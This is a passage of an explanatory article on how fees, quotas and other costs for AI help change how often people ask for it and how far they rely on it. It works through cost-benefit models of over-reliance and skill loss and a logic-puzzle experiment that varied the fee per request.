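# Putting a Price on AI Help: How Costs Change When People Ask and How Much They Rely

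## What it means to charge for AI help

People who get help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system often give up money, points that count towards a reward, or time spent waiting. This charge can affect how often they ask and how much of the work they still do themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Each solved puzzle earned 15 cents. Pressing a button marked "Get AI help" revealed the place of one object, but each press took 1.5 cents from some players' bonuses and 2.7 cents from others'. Someone who was stuck could keep trying without help, buy one place and work out the rest, or keep pressing until there was hardly anything left to work out.

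The button provides on-demand help, which the AI gives only when the person asks. Its price is an explicit cost, a stated charge for using the help. Working alone has an unstated cost, the effort cost, which is the time and mental strain of doing the task unaided. A person deciding whether to press the button weighs the explicit cost against the effort cost.

### The decisions a price can affect

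A charge can affect whether people ask for AI help, when and how much they ask for, and how far they follow it. These can change independently. In experiments on general judgement, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people requested AI advice less often when they were paid for correct answers. When the advice appeared automatically, the same payment made people more likely to override it, an effect that counting requests alone would miss.

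People who make the same number of requests can differ in when they ask. One person might ask for help as soon as they see the puzzle, while another works for three minutes and asks when stuck. Wu and colleagues measure this difference with solo share, the fraction of the time on a problem that a person spends working alone before first asking for help.

The size of the request also matters. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) draws on older research that separates instrumental help, which is enough support to keep working on the problem oneself, from executive help, which is the solution. A student who asks for the sum of two fractions, rather than how to start, misses the practice of adding them. A flat fee per request may favour executive help, because when a hint and a full solution cost the same, the solution is the better buy for anyone who only wants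 to finish.

Once the help arrives, the person can adopt it, move partway towards it or ignore it. For numerical answers, researchers measure this by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first answer towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them. Someone who guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The person has already paid the fee and can't recover it, so someone who considered only the costs they could still change would ignore it when deciding how much to rely on the advice. Experiments are needed to test whether people actually do this.

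### Reliance, delegation and offloading

Reliance means using AI help or following AI advice. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people also rely on systems to save time or lighten their workload. The distinction matters for pricing because a fee can reduce use without changing anyone's opinion of the AI.

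People over-rely on AI when they ask for or follow its help but would have done better working alone. They under-rely on it when they refuse or ignore help that would have led to a better result. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who under-relies on AI by rejecting its accurate diagnosis.

Delegation means handing all or part of a task to the AI, which goes further than taking its advice. In the studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, the person hears the AI's advice but makes the final decision. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, use "delegation" to mean outsourcing a large part of the mental work. They contrast it with amplification, where the person and AI together do better than either could alone and the person's own ability stays intact. Their work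 is a conceptual framework with a computer simulation, so it provides terms for the distinction but no evidence about people.

Cognitive offloading, the broadest of these terms, covers any use of an outside tool to reduce one's own mental work. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a study of programmers who work with large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), takes its definition from the psychologists Risko and Gilbert and gives the example of a calendar reminder. Some researchers think chatbots allow something more drastic. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) adopts the term cognitive surrender, which Shaw and Nave use for taking an AI's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. A student using a calculator still decides what to calculate, but a chatbot can take over that decision too.

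### Two standards of over-reliance

To say that working alone would have "served better" is to assume some standard of better, and researchers use two.

By the accuracy standard, people over-rely when they follow the source less likely to be right. Nearly all the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use some version of this standard. Ten of the 22 count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. Another ten look at whether the advice changed the person's answer. In these, a person who switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one relied on it wrongly. A person who was already wrong and agreed with a wrong AI is not counted as relying on it rightly or wrongly.

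Scoring people by how each case turned out can count good decisions as over-reliance. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a person in 60%, and the person cannot tell which cases the AI gets wrong. The best policy is to follow the AI every time, yet this would be counted as over-reliance in one case out of ten. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the contradiction that results. A team that does worse than the AI alone seems to be under-relying on it, but most of the team's losses may come from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition labels over-reliance. The paper proposes measuring how likely a person is to follow the AI when the two disagree, and comparing this with the level a rational decision-maker would choose on the same information to get the highest expected payoff. A person over-relies if they follow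 the AI more often than that, and under-relies if they follow it less often.

Guo and colleagues also split the resulting loss into two parts, which is useful for studying prices. Suppose a person and an AI disagree ten times, and following the AI is the better choice in six of those cases. A person who follows it nine times relies on it too much, and the resulting loss is called reliance loss. A person who follows it six times relies on it the right amount, but if their own judgement was better in two of those six cases, they incur discrimination loss. A fee can reduce the number of requests, but it gives no information about which ones to drop, so any improvement in selection has to come from the person's own sense of when the AI is worth consulting.

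A person's overall benefit is the value of being right minus the effort and fees, so it depends on more than accuracy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) used this kind of cost-benefit thinking, borrowed from behavioural economics, to explain why people agree with an AI that is wrong. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) showed with a simple model that even a perfectly rational and fully informed person may follow the less accurate source.

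Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one loses 10 cents, and the person values the effort of thinking the problem through at 2 cents. The person would be right 80% of the time and the AI 75%. Working alone brings an expected 6 cents, or 4 after subtracting the effort, while accepting a free answer from the AI brings 5. Accepting is therefore over-reliance by the standard of accuracy but sensible by the standard of overall benefit. If the AI's answer costs 2 cents, accepting it brings only 3, and working alone is better. In the model, how much less accurate a free AI can be and still be worth accepting equals the value of the effort saved divided by the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer. Here that is 2 divided by 20, or ten percentage points. The tolerable gap shrinks as the stakes rise. Holstein and colleagues still call such acceptance overreliance, but they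 blame the incentives rather than the person.

The standards can also disagree in the opposite direction. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people used a chatbot for sums as simple as 27 plus 56, although easy tasks took longer with the chatbot than without it. If the chatbot gets the sum right, they have not over-relied by the accuracy standard, but they have by overall benefit, and a fee would make that over-reliance worse. A fee also means that some requests that were worth making for free are no longer worth making, so people who keep asking exactly as before over-rely more by overall benefit but no more by accuracy.

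Which standard fits depends largely on who bears the consequences of mistakes. A patient who gets the wrong diagnosis doesn't benefit from the effort the doctor saved. But someone solving puzzles for a bonus can reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for less effort. Effects on later skill are harder to classify. Maier and colleagues note that even correct help can reduce learning because it removes the practice. A full account of overall benefit would include that loss, but learners may not recognise it when they ask for help.

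### Forms of cost

The puzzle button carries a fee per request, the same for each act of asking. Anthropic's *Pricing* has an example from the software trade: developers pay $10 for every 1,000 web searches that the company's Claude models make, or one cent a search, however many results come back. (The text that Claude reads and writes costs extra.)

A per-unit fee rises with the amount of help used. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), an experiment with sliding-block puzzles, people chose how many moves the AI would make for them at 5 cents a move. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot switched to unit pricing on June 1, 2026. GitHub (2026) explained that under the old system, which counted requests, a quick question and an autonomous coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount. It therefore introduced credits, which users spend according to the number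 of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Some subscribers with annual plans remain on the old system, according to GitHub's *Overview of request-based billing (legacy)*.

With an up-front purchase, a person pays for access before needing help. Copilot Pro costs $10 a month and comes with $10 of credits, but code completions don't use any credits, so a subscriber pays nothing extra for each one. Experimenters use up-front purchases to measure willingness to pay, the highest price a person would accept for access. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the use of an AI tool under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism. Each participant names a bid, a random draw sets a price, and the participant buys at that price if the bid is at least as high. Because the bid doesn't affect the price, participants do best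 by bidding what the tool is worth to them. If they bid less, they may miss a price they would have accepted, and if they bid more, they may pay more than the tool is worth to them.

Under a quota, a person gets a fixed number of free requests and then no more help. Free users of ChatGPT have limits on creating images, uploading files and analysing data, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* tells those who reach a limit to wait until it resets. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI removed the limit on everyday text messages in August 2026. A request within the quota costs no money, but it leaves one fewer for later, so a careful user will treat requests as scarce.

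Waiting is a cost even when the help is free, and some companies charge more for faster replies. For every million tokens Claude Opus 5.5 writes, Anthropic charges $20 at normal speed, $40 in a fast mode, and $10 if the customer accepts batch processing without an immediate reply. Charges can also be combined, as in the sliding-block experiment, which charged one cent a second on top of its fee per move.

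### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers use mathematical models to calculate what a person with given aims, beliefs and costs ought to do. The results provide a benchmark, but they cannot show that anyone behaves that way.

Experiments that assign fees at random can show that price changes how often people ask for help. They provide weaker evidence about the effects of that help. If people who bought help later do worse than people who did not, the help may have harmed them, or people who were already weaker may have bought more of it. To judge whether people use too much help, an experimenter also needs to know the right amount. This requires a task simple enough to calculate how often a person succeeds alone, how often they succeed with help, and what each success is worth. Memory experiments in which people give up points for reminders meet that condition, but most chatbot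 studies do not.

Bids measure how much people value access, which depends on what they expect from the AI as well as what it delivers. Paying people to work without AI poses the same choice as charging them for help, though they may not respond to a bonus as they do to a fee. Delays and quotas are closer to daily life in schools and offices, but they restrict help as well as making it more burdensome to use, so the two effects can be hard to separate.

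Much of the wider research on reliance is of limited use here, despite its volume. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices and seven simulated the AI. Twenty had people answer first and then see the advice. This design is good for measuring how far people follow advice, but it usually leaves out the decision to ask for it.

Market data record what customers do with their own money. In principle, researchers can use them to estimate price elasticity, the percentage change in use for a one per cent change in price. In practice, other things change at around the same time as the price. GitHub, for example, tightened its usage limits for individual subscribers a few weeks before it changed its billing. A bill also shows only how much help a customer bought, not whether the customer could have managed without it.

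## The theory: when asking is worth the price

Researchers had tended to blame over-reliance on cognitive bias or misplaced trust, and were puzzled that explaining the AI's answers didn't reduce it. Vasconcelos et al. proposed a cost-benefit account instead. They argued that people choose, often without noticing, between working on the problem and taking the AI's answer, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes working on the problem noticeably easier.

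They tested the idea with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot. By the accuracy standard, people over-relied more in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where the answer was easier to check. Highlighting the AI's proposed route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in the largest, where it saved the most searching. Written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace themselves, reduced over-reliance no more than giving no explanation.

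Vasconcelos et al. also put a price on the effort. They asked 76 people to choose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. After each choice, they adjusted the smaller reward to get closer to the amount at which the person would find both options equally attractive. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for written directions, a difference of just under two cents. If people weigh effort against money in this way, a fee for AI help should enter the same calculation.

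### The threshold for free advice

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, wrote the choice between accepting an AI's answer and solving the problem oneself as a formula. Holstein and colleagues built on it to explain over-reliance. Their version has five quantities:

- γ, the reward for a correct answer
- β, the loss for a wrong one
- λ, the effort cost of solving the problem alone
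- P_H, the probability that the person gets it right alone
- P_AI, the probability that the AI is right

A person who accepts a free answer from the AI can expect

P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β.

A person who works alone can expect

P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ.

The effort cost comes off in full because the person makes the effort whether or not the answer turns out to be right. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of accepting:

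(P_AI − P_H) × (γ + β) + λ.

The person accepts if this is zero or more, which means that

P_AI − P_H ≥ −λ / (γ + β).

The right side is the negative of the accuracy gap that even a rational, fully informed person will tolerate in a free AI. Higher stakes narrow this gap, but it closes only if effort costs nothing. Holstein and colleagues therefore conclude that training people or explaining the AI better won't be enough to prevent over-reliance.

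The result depends on strong assumptions. The person cares only about the expected payoff, trusts the AI's stated confidence, and either accepts its answer in full or ignores it. Bansal and colleagues also assume that the person is equally accurate on every problem.

### Adding a fee

Neither formula includes a charge for advice. Adding one is an extension of the published rule, though a small one: Bansal and colleagues point out that a cost of accepting leaves the form of the problem unchanged. Let c be the fee for an answer, in the same units as the reward. Accepting now brings c less than before, so its advantage is (P_AI − P_H) × (γ + β) + λ − c, and the person buys the answer if

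P_AI − P_H ≥ (c − λ) / (γ + β).

The fee discourages asking and the effort cost encourages it, so only the difference between them matters. P_AI also has a slightly different meaning here, because someone who has to pay first must usually guess how accurate the AI's answer will be. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the AI's answer and confidence before choosing.

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one earns 0, and the effort of working alone is equivalent to losing 2 points. The person is right 80% of the time and the AI 70%. Working alone is then worth an average of 8 − 2 = 6 points, whatever the fee for using the AI.

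| Fee | Threshold for P_AI − P_H | Lowest AI accuracy worth paying for | Value of buying from the 70% AI | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 60% | 7 | Ask the AI |
| 1 | −0.1 | 70% | 6 | Either |
| 2 | 0 | 80% | 5 | Work alone |
| 4 | +0.2 | 100% | 3 | Work alone |

When the AI is free, the person follows it even though it is less accurate than they are. A fee of 1 makes the two choices equally good. A fee of 2 equals the effort cost, so the person buys help only if the AI is at least as accurate as they are. At a fee of 4, the person turns down an AI that is up to 20 percentage points more accurate, which here means any AI that is less than perfect. Judged by accuracy, a fee can therefore correct over-reliance or create under-reliance.

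Even the well-chosen fee, which raises the share of correct answers from 70% to 80%, lowers the person's own benefit from 7 points to 6, because they were making a sensible trade when the AI was free. A hospital or an employer that cares mainly about correct answers might still want the fee. Holstein and colleagues propose the opposite remedy, a bonus for correct independent work, which they tested in an experiment. In the example, the bonus would have to be 2.5 points to make up for 2 points of effort, because the person earns it only 80% of the time. The person would end up with 8 points, but someone else would have to pay the bonus.

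The right fee is hard to set because the same problem takes some people more effort than others. At a fee of 2 points, someone who finds a problem exhausting and would give up 5 points to avoid solving it will still buy from an AI up to 30 percentage points less accurate than they are. Someone who enjoys the problem and would give up only half a point will refuse an AI that is 10 percentage points more accurate. The first person over-relies on the AI and the second under-relies. One person's effort also varies from problem to problem, so even a fee set for each person would sometimes be wrong.

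### What the rule predicts

The most direct prediction is that people will ask for help less often when the fee is higher. The requests they drop should be those with the least to gain, such as help with problems they could solve with little effort. Language models, however, sometimes ask more often when the penalty for asking rises. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) describes tests of whether models would consult an expert under different score penalties. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, raising the penalty from zero to 0.1 points should have cut requests by 12.9 percentage points, but requests rose by 5 percentage points. People may respond more sensibly, but the example is a reason to check the direction of the effect as well as its size.

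A fee should also lead people to ask later. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses a rule from research on the value of computation, which says to keep working as long as another step is worth its cost. Someone who is stuck and will eventually buy the answer saves the fee if another minute of trying succeeds. That minute is worthwhile if the chance of success multiplied by the fee is greater than the cost of the minute's effort. If a minute costs 0.5 points and the fee is 2 points, they should keep trying as long as the next minute has more than a 25% chance of success. If the fee is 4 points, a chance above 12.5% is enough. If help is free, there is no fee to save, so they should ask at once.

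Each failed attempt usually makes the next one less likely to succeed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) assumes this about AI agents that can search again or ask a human, and the assumption is reasonable for people solving puzzles too. If it holds, a person facing a higher fee takes longer to reach the point where asking is better, so their solo share should rise. But if the fee exceeds the value of a solution, they should never ask, and should give up once further effort looks pointless. Measuring solo share only among people who eventually asked would miss those who gave up.

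The unit of charging should affect how much people ask for at a time. A flat fee per request favours full solutions over hints and gives people a reason to bundle several questions into one request, so they might make fewer requests but get just as much help. A per-unit fee removes the reason to bundle. In the sliding-block experiment, *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, ten AI moves cost 50 cents whether a player requested them together or one by one, although the separate charge for time could still encourage fewer interruptions. Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles can't test bundling, because each request revealed exactly one object.

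Once someone has paid, they face the same threshold as for free advice, so a person who paid 4 points should give the answer the same weight as one who paid nothing. Even if buyers followed advice more closely than people who got it free, that alone would not refute the theory, because people who choose to pay probably expected more from the AI. A fairer test compares people who were willing to pay the same amount but were charged different prices, which the random draw in the BDM mechanism makes possible.

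### The loss of future skill

The rule covers only the current problem, but solving a problem is also practice for the next one. Let s be the value of the skill that a person forgoes by asking. Someone who took this into account would buy help only if P_AI − P_H were at least (c + s − λ) / (γ + β). If s is 1.5 points in the earlier example, free help is worth 5.5 points rather than 7, so working alone, at 6, is better. A person who overlooks the lost practice will ask anyway, but a fee of 1.5 points would lead them to choose as if they had counted it.

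This is the main argument for charging more than the help costs to supply. A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm that a decision-maker ignores. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proposes one on automation, to make firms account for the consumer demand they destroy when they lay off workers. When people lose skill by relying on AI, much of the harm falls on the person who pays the charge, so the case for it depends on showing that they overlook that loss.

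One reason they might is that the benefit arrives at once and the loss builds up slowly. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that users will often reward an AI for saving them effort or making them feel capable, and that these reactions may be weak evidence of how their abilities change over time. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports a "use-now, pay-later" effect among clinicians who plan radiotherapy. One clinician compared the skill to a muscle that shrinks from lack of use. These are personal accounts, so they show that some professionals notice a decline but not how large it is.

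People may also not foresee having to work without the AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 191 people could use a chatbot without penalty on 12 fraction problems, and then the experimenters removed it with no warning. On the three remaining problems, they did worse and persisted less than 163 people who had worked alone throughout. Participants who expected the chatbot to stay had little reason to consider the practice they were losing.

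Even someone who foresees the loss may give it little weight. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a choice between more output now and more skill later. Skill changes over time according to

dS/dt = κ × [S̄ × (1 − u) − S],

where S is current skill, S̄ is the person's potential, u is how intensively they use AI (from 0 to 1), and κ sets the speed of change. If u stays at one half, skill drifts towards half its potential. That is an assumption of the model and not a measured rate. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) uses the same equation with a discount rate of 33% a year for a manager and 10% for a worker. At those rates, a permanent loss of skill worth 1 point a year counts as about 3 points to the manager and 10 to the worker. A manager who decides how much AI the worker uses will therefore ignore most of the loss as the worker sees it.

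*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about firms. Keeping a less skilled worker involved in a task that AI could do reduces output today, so only the value of future skill can justify it. That value depends on whether anyone will need the skill. A tourist who asks AI to translate one menu loses no skill worth protecting, so a surcharge would only discourage a useful request.

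*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows how these losses could eventually outweigh the gains from AI. In its basic model, people add effort until a little more would no longer be worthwhile, so they put in less when AI does part of the work. This doesn't reduce output if skill is fixed, but if effort also builds skill, more capable assistance can lower productivity in the long run. The paper suggests "usage frictions" as one remedy, and a fee is an obvious candidate.

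A flat fee is a crude friction, though. Aouad and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test, but those who asked conceptual questions or adapted the AI's suggestions by hand kept their skills. So the value of s depends on what a person asks and what they do with the reply. With a flat fee per request, a developer pays as much to have code explained as to have it written, and may pay more in total for explanations, since understanding tends to take several questions.

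### Misjudged accuracy and effort

A more basic objection is that people don't know the numbers the rule uses. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that effort and human accuracy are hard to observe and vary between people and tasks. They also note that biases and attitudes to risk may keep people from choosing the option with the highest expected payoff.

Overconfidence makes a fee more harmful. Suppose the person in the example is right only 60% of the time but believes it is 80%. When the AI is free, they rightly follow it. At a fee of 2, they expect 6 points from working alone and 5 from the AI, so they work alone, but this earns them only 4. If they had known their true accuracy, they would have paid the fee and earned 5.

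Misjudging the AI's accuracy matters just as much. Someone who thinks a 70% AI is right 90% of the time will keep buying help at a fee of 2, because they expect 7 points and get 5. Users often know little about how accurate the AI is. Wu and colleagues, for example, never told their participants that the help was always correct. Charging a fee doesn't give users this information, and it could mislead them further if they take a high price as a sign of quality.

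A fee can help when people overestimate the effort of working alone. Yu and colleagues asked one group of people to predict how much effort simple tasks would take and had another group do them. On a seven-point scale, people expected working alone to take 2.66 points of effort, but those who did it reported 2.36. The predictions for working with AI were accurate, so people expected AI to save 0.90 points of effort when it saved only 0.62. Suppose someone in the worked example expects working alone to take 2 points of effort when it really takes 0.5. Working alone would be worth 7.5 points to them and free AI 7, but they expect only 6 from working alone, so they ask AI. Any fee above 1 point would lead them to work alone, improving both their accuracy and their overall benefit.

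An experimenter can't simply use time to measure effort. In a related study of 1,237 people, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found no overall difference in completion time between people who used AI and people who worked alone, but those with AI reported 0.61 points less effort on the seven-point scale. A fee based only on the minutes saved would leave out this reduction in effort, which is a good part of what people are paying for.

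Past choices can also affect the next one, whereas the rule treats each problem separately. In another experiment from *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu and colleagues assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI on later tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. If the habit works the same way when help costs money, a fee on early requests could reduce later ones even after the fee is removed.

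### Advice that changes the decision

Besides saving effort, people may follow advice they doubt because a mistake is worse for them if they made it against a recommendation, as McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) propose in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may face a backlash if the defendant reoffends, and so may follow the advice even with good reasons to release. This pressure begins only when the judge sees the recommendation. A fee could prevent it by discouraging the request, but would not make it easier for a judge who has already paid to disagree. McLaughlin and Spiess find that an algorithm can improve decisions by withholding its advice when it is unsure, whereas a uniform fee would be the same whether or not the algorithm was sure.

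The rule also leaves out people who take the advice and then investigate further. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a rational person who receives free advice and then decides how much more information to gather at their own expense. The advice never lowers the expected quality of the final decision if only two states of the world are possible, such as a patient having a disease or not, but it can when there are three. In the paper's example, a treatment helps low-risk patients a little and severe cases a lot, but harms patients with a third condition. Without advice, a doctor would order tests. The advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip them, even though the tests would have led to better treatment.

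The doctor in this example is no worse off, because the savings on tests make up for the poorer decisions, but the patient gets none of those savings. A fee that deterred the doctor from asking could therefore improve the patient's treatment, even though the advice is informative. Chen and colleagues also find that where advice can do this kind of harm, making it more informative may worsen decisions before it improves them.

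## An experiment that varied the fee: logic puzzles

Wu, Belem and colleagues randomly assigned which of the two fees puzzle solvers paid for help. They analysed data from 124 people, who went through three phases. In the first, everyone solved puzzles alone, to measure their ability before any help. In the second, which lasted 20 minutes, 42 people kept working alone while the other 82 could press the help button. In the third, the researchers removed the button and everyone worked alone again.

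A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, so the fees of 1.5 and 2.7 cents equaled 0.1 and 0.18 points. Players could press the button more than once on the same puzzle.

The AI was simulated and always revealed a correct place. If it had made an early mistake, some players might have stopped trusting it, and their distrust would have been hard to separate from the effect of the fee. But because nobody received wrong advice, the experiment can't show whether people who pay for advice are more or less likely to follow it when it is wrong. By the accuracy standard, accepting what this AI revealed was never over-reliance, and the only possible mistake was to turn down its help.

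### The effect on requests

Participants made 6.67 requests on average at the lower fee and half as many, 3.33, when the fee was 80% higher. This is consistent with the theory's prediction that requests fall as the fee rises.

These averages allow a rough calculation of price elasticity. Percentage changes depend on which fee one starts from, so it is safer to compare logarithms:

ln(3.33 / 6.67) / ln(0.18 / 0.10) = −0.69 / 0.59 ≈ −1.2

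On this estimate, a 1% higher fee goes with about 1.2% fewer requests. The averages also imply that spending on help hardly changed, since 6.67 requests cost 10 cents at the lower fee and 3.33 cost 9 cents at the higher fee. The figures would look much the same if each person in both groups had set aside about ten cents for help.

The evidence for any difference is weak, however. The comparison had a one-sided p-value below 0.10. This means that if the fee made no difference, a gap this large in the predicted direction would turn up by chance in fewer than one in ten such experiments. Researchers usually want fewer than one in 20, and they count gaps in both directions, which makes the usual test about four times as strict. If the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10, a conventional 95% interval for the difference would run from somewhat below zero to more than seven requests. The data would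 then be compatible with a fee that changed nothing and with one that put people off almost completely. To detect a difference of this size reliably, the experiment would have needed roughly 240 to 390 people with access to the button instead of 82. (These figures are approximate calculations from the published result.)

An average can also halve because fewer people ask at all or because the same people ask less. In this experiment, 33 of the 82 people who had the button (40%) never pressed it during the 20 minutes.

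The puzzle experiment can't show how much of that restraint is due to the fee, because it had no group with a free button. It can only compare a fee of 2.7 cents with a fee of 1.5 cents, and the step from nothing to 1.5 cents might matter more or less than the step from 1.5 to 2.7. Yu and colleagues found that people used a free chatbot on 47% of simple tasks, although it saved them no significant time. That result is a poor substitute for the missing group, because the tasks included sums and spelling out simple facts, and a chatbot is a different kind of help from a button that reveals one object.

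### The price of a whole answer

Whether the 33 people were right to abstain depends partly on how much the button could help them. If each press reveals an object the player hasn't already seen, five presses solve the puzzle, because the sixth object must go in the only place left. The table shows what this would cost. All its figures are calculated from the fees and rewards.

| | Lower fee | Higher fee |
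|---|---|---|
| Price of one object | 0.10 points (1.5 cents) | 0.18 points (2.7 cents) |
| Price of five objects | 0.50 points (7.5 cents) | 0.90 points (13.5 cents) |
| Left over from the reward | 0.50 points (7.5 cents) | 0.10 points (1.5 cents) |
| Buying beats working alone if the chance of solving alone is below | 50% | 10% |

A player certain to fail alone would therefore gain by buying the answer at either fee. A player willing to think a little could do better by stopping after four objects were revealed. Only two orders would then be possible, and since the puzzle has one solution, the clues must rule out one of them. This approach would leave a profit of 0.6 points at the lower fee and 0.28 at the higher one.

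The last row of the table comes from the theory's threshold, assuming that the AI is always right, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer carries no penalty. This calculation ignores the effort of working through a puzzle. If that effort feels as bad as losing 0.2 points, the two thresholds rise to 70% and 30%.

Time also affects the comparison, because the second phase lasted 20 minutes however many puzzles a person finished. Suppose someone working alone takes 90 seconds a puzzle and solves 60% of them. They attempt about 13 puzzles and earn 8 points. Someone who buys five objects every time and needs only 30 seconds a puzzle finishes 40, earning 20 points at the lower fee but only 4 at the higher one. The speeds are invented, and the example assumes the puzzles don't run out, but it shows how a difference of 1.2 cents an object could determine whether handing over every puzzle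 earns more than working alone.

Few people can have followed that strategy. Even at the lower fee, the average player bought fewer than seven objects in 20 minutes, little more than one complete answer requires. This suggests that people used the button too little to maximize their earnings after fees, leaving aside effort and enjoyment. Confirming this would require knowing how many puzzles they failed.

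A similar game gives some idea. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same team, also with six objects to put in order. In its final phase, two groups of people who had never used AI put an average of 4.61 and 4.99 objects in the right place. Nobody can place exactly five objects correctly, because the sixth would then be right too. Given these averages, even the better group must have left at least a sixth of their puzzles unsolved, and possibly as many as half.

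If players in the fee experiment attempted about 13 puzzles in 20 minutes and failed a sixth of them, each would have earned more by buying a complete answer for about two puzzles. Buying both answers would have added 15 cents to the bonus at the lower fee and 3 cents at the higher one. Participants in the earlier experiment, by comparison, received $9 for about an hour. So players probably did rely on the AI less than would have earned them the most money, but the loss may have been too small to give them a reason to care.

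They may also have had good reasons to refuse. Participants didn't know that the AI was always right, and a complete answer needs every revealed object to be right. Someone who expected to fail alone, and who thought each object had an independent chance of being correct, would have to put that chance above 87% for five objects to be worth buying at the lower fee, and above 98% at the higher one. A person who thought the AI was right 85% of the time would be sensible to refuse at either fee. Participants could have learned that the AI was more reliable than that by trying the button a few times, but the 33 who never pressed it had no chance to.

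Others may have wanted practice for the third phase, when they would not have the button, or may have liked solving puzzles. Overall benefit includes the value of both practice and enjoyment, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 33 made a mistake by that standard.

### After the button was gone

The researchers compared performance before and after by reward rate, the number of objects a person places correctly per minute. The rate combines speed and accuracy, so a person can't improve it much by rushing through puzzles and getting them wrong.

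People who had asked for help performed worse in the third phase. Accuracy was about the same across the groups that the researchers compared, but speed differed. The fastest group averaged 86.8 seconds a puzzle, the next 92.2 and the slowest 111.8. In the experiment with fraction problems, people also did worse after losing a free chatbot.

This comparison doesn't show that the help made people slower, because slower solvers may have pressed the button more often. The researchers excluded people whose survey answers about using the AI contradicted the log of their presses. Only people with access to the button could fail that check, so excluding them may have left the groups with AI slightly more attentive than the group without.

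How well people did with the AI available was a misleading guide to how they would do without it in the third phase. When the researchers used this earlier performance to predict third-phase reward rates, they overestimated people who had asked for help, because part of those people's earlier success had come from the AI's help. A teacher or employer who judged people by their work with AI could make the same mistake.

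### Solo share and the ability model

Wu, Belem and colleagues also wanted to know whether people with a higher solo share, who work longer before asking for help, learn more. If someone never asks for help on a puzzle, all the time up to their final answer counts as solo time.

The researchers needed to measure learning, but scores are a noisy guide to ability because a person can get lucky on a puzzle or lose concentration for a minute. They therefore used a Bayesian model, which treats ability as a hidden quantity and estimates it from the observed scores, along with how uncertain the estimate is.

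The model has three steps. In the first, each person has an initial ability, θ₁. People with higher ability should be more accurate and take less time, so the model describes their accuracy, A₁, and the logarithm of their response time, R₁, as

A₁ ~ Normal(μ_A + θ₁, σ_A)

R₁ ~ Normal(μ_R − θ₁, σ_R)

The sign ~ means that the scores follow a bell curve centered on the first value in the brackets. The width of the curve is σ, and μ is the score of a person with average ability.

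In the second step, each person's ability changes by an amount δ, which may be positive or negative:

δ ~ Normal(α₀ + α_θ × θ₁ + α_solo × Solo, σ_δ)

Here α₀ is the expected change for a person with average initial ability and average solo share. The other two coefficients measure how the change varies with initial ability and with solo share.

In the third step, the person's new ability is θ₃ = θ₁ + δ, which produces third-phase accuracy and response time the same way θ₁ produced them in the first phase. The model doesn't use second-phase scores, so the button's contribution isn't counted as the person's skill.

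The researchers then fitted a second version, with the number of requests in place of solo share. The main estimates were as follows:

| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in ability (α₀) | 0.668 | 0.485 to 0.851 |
| Initial ability (α_θ) | −0.531 | −0.756 to −0.307 |
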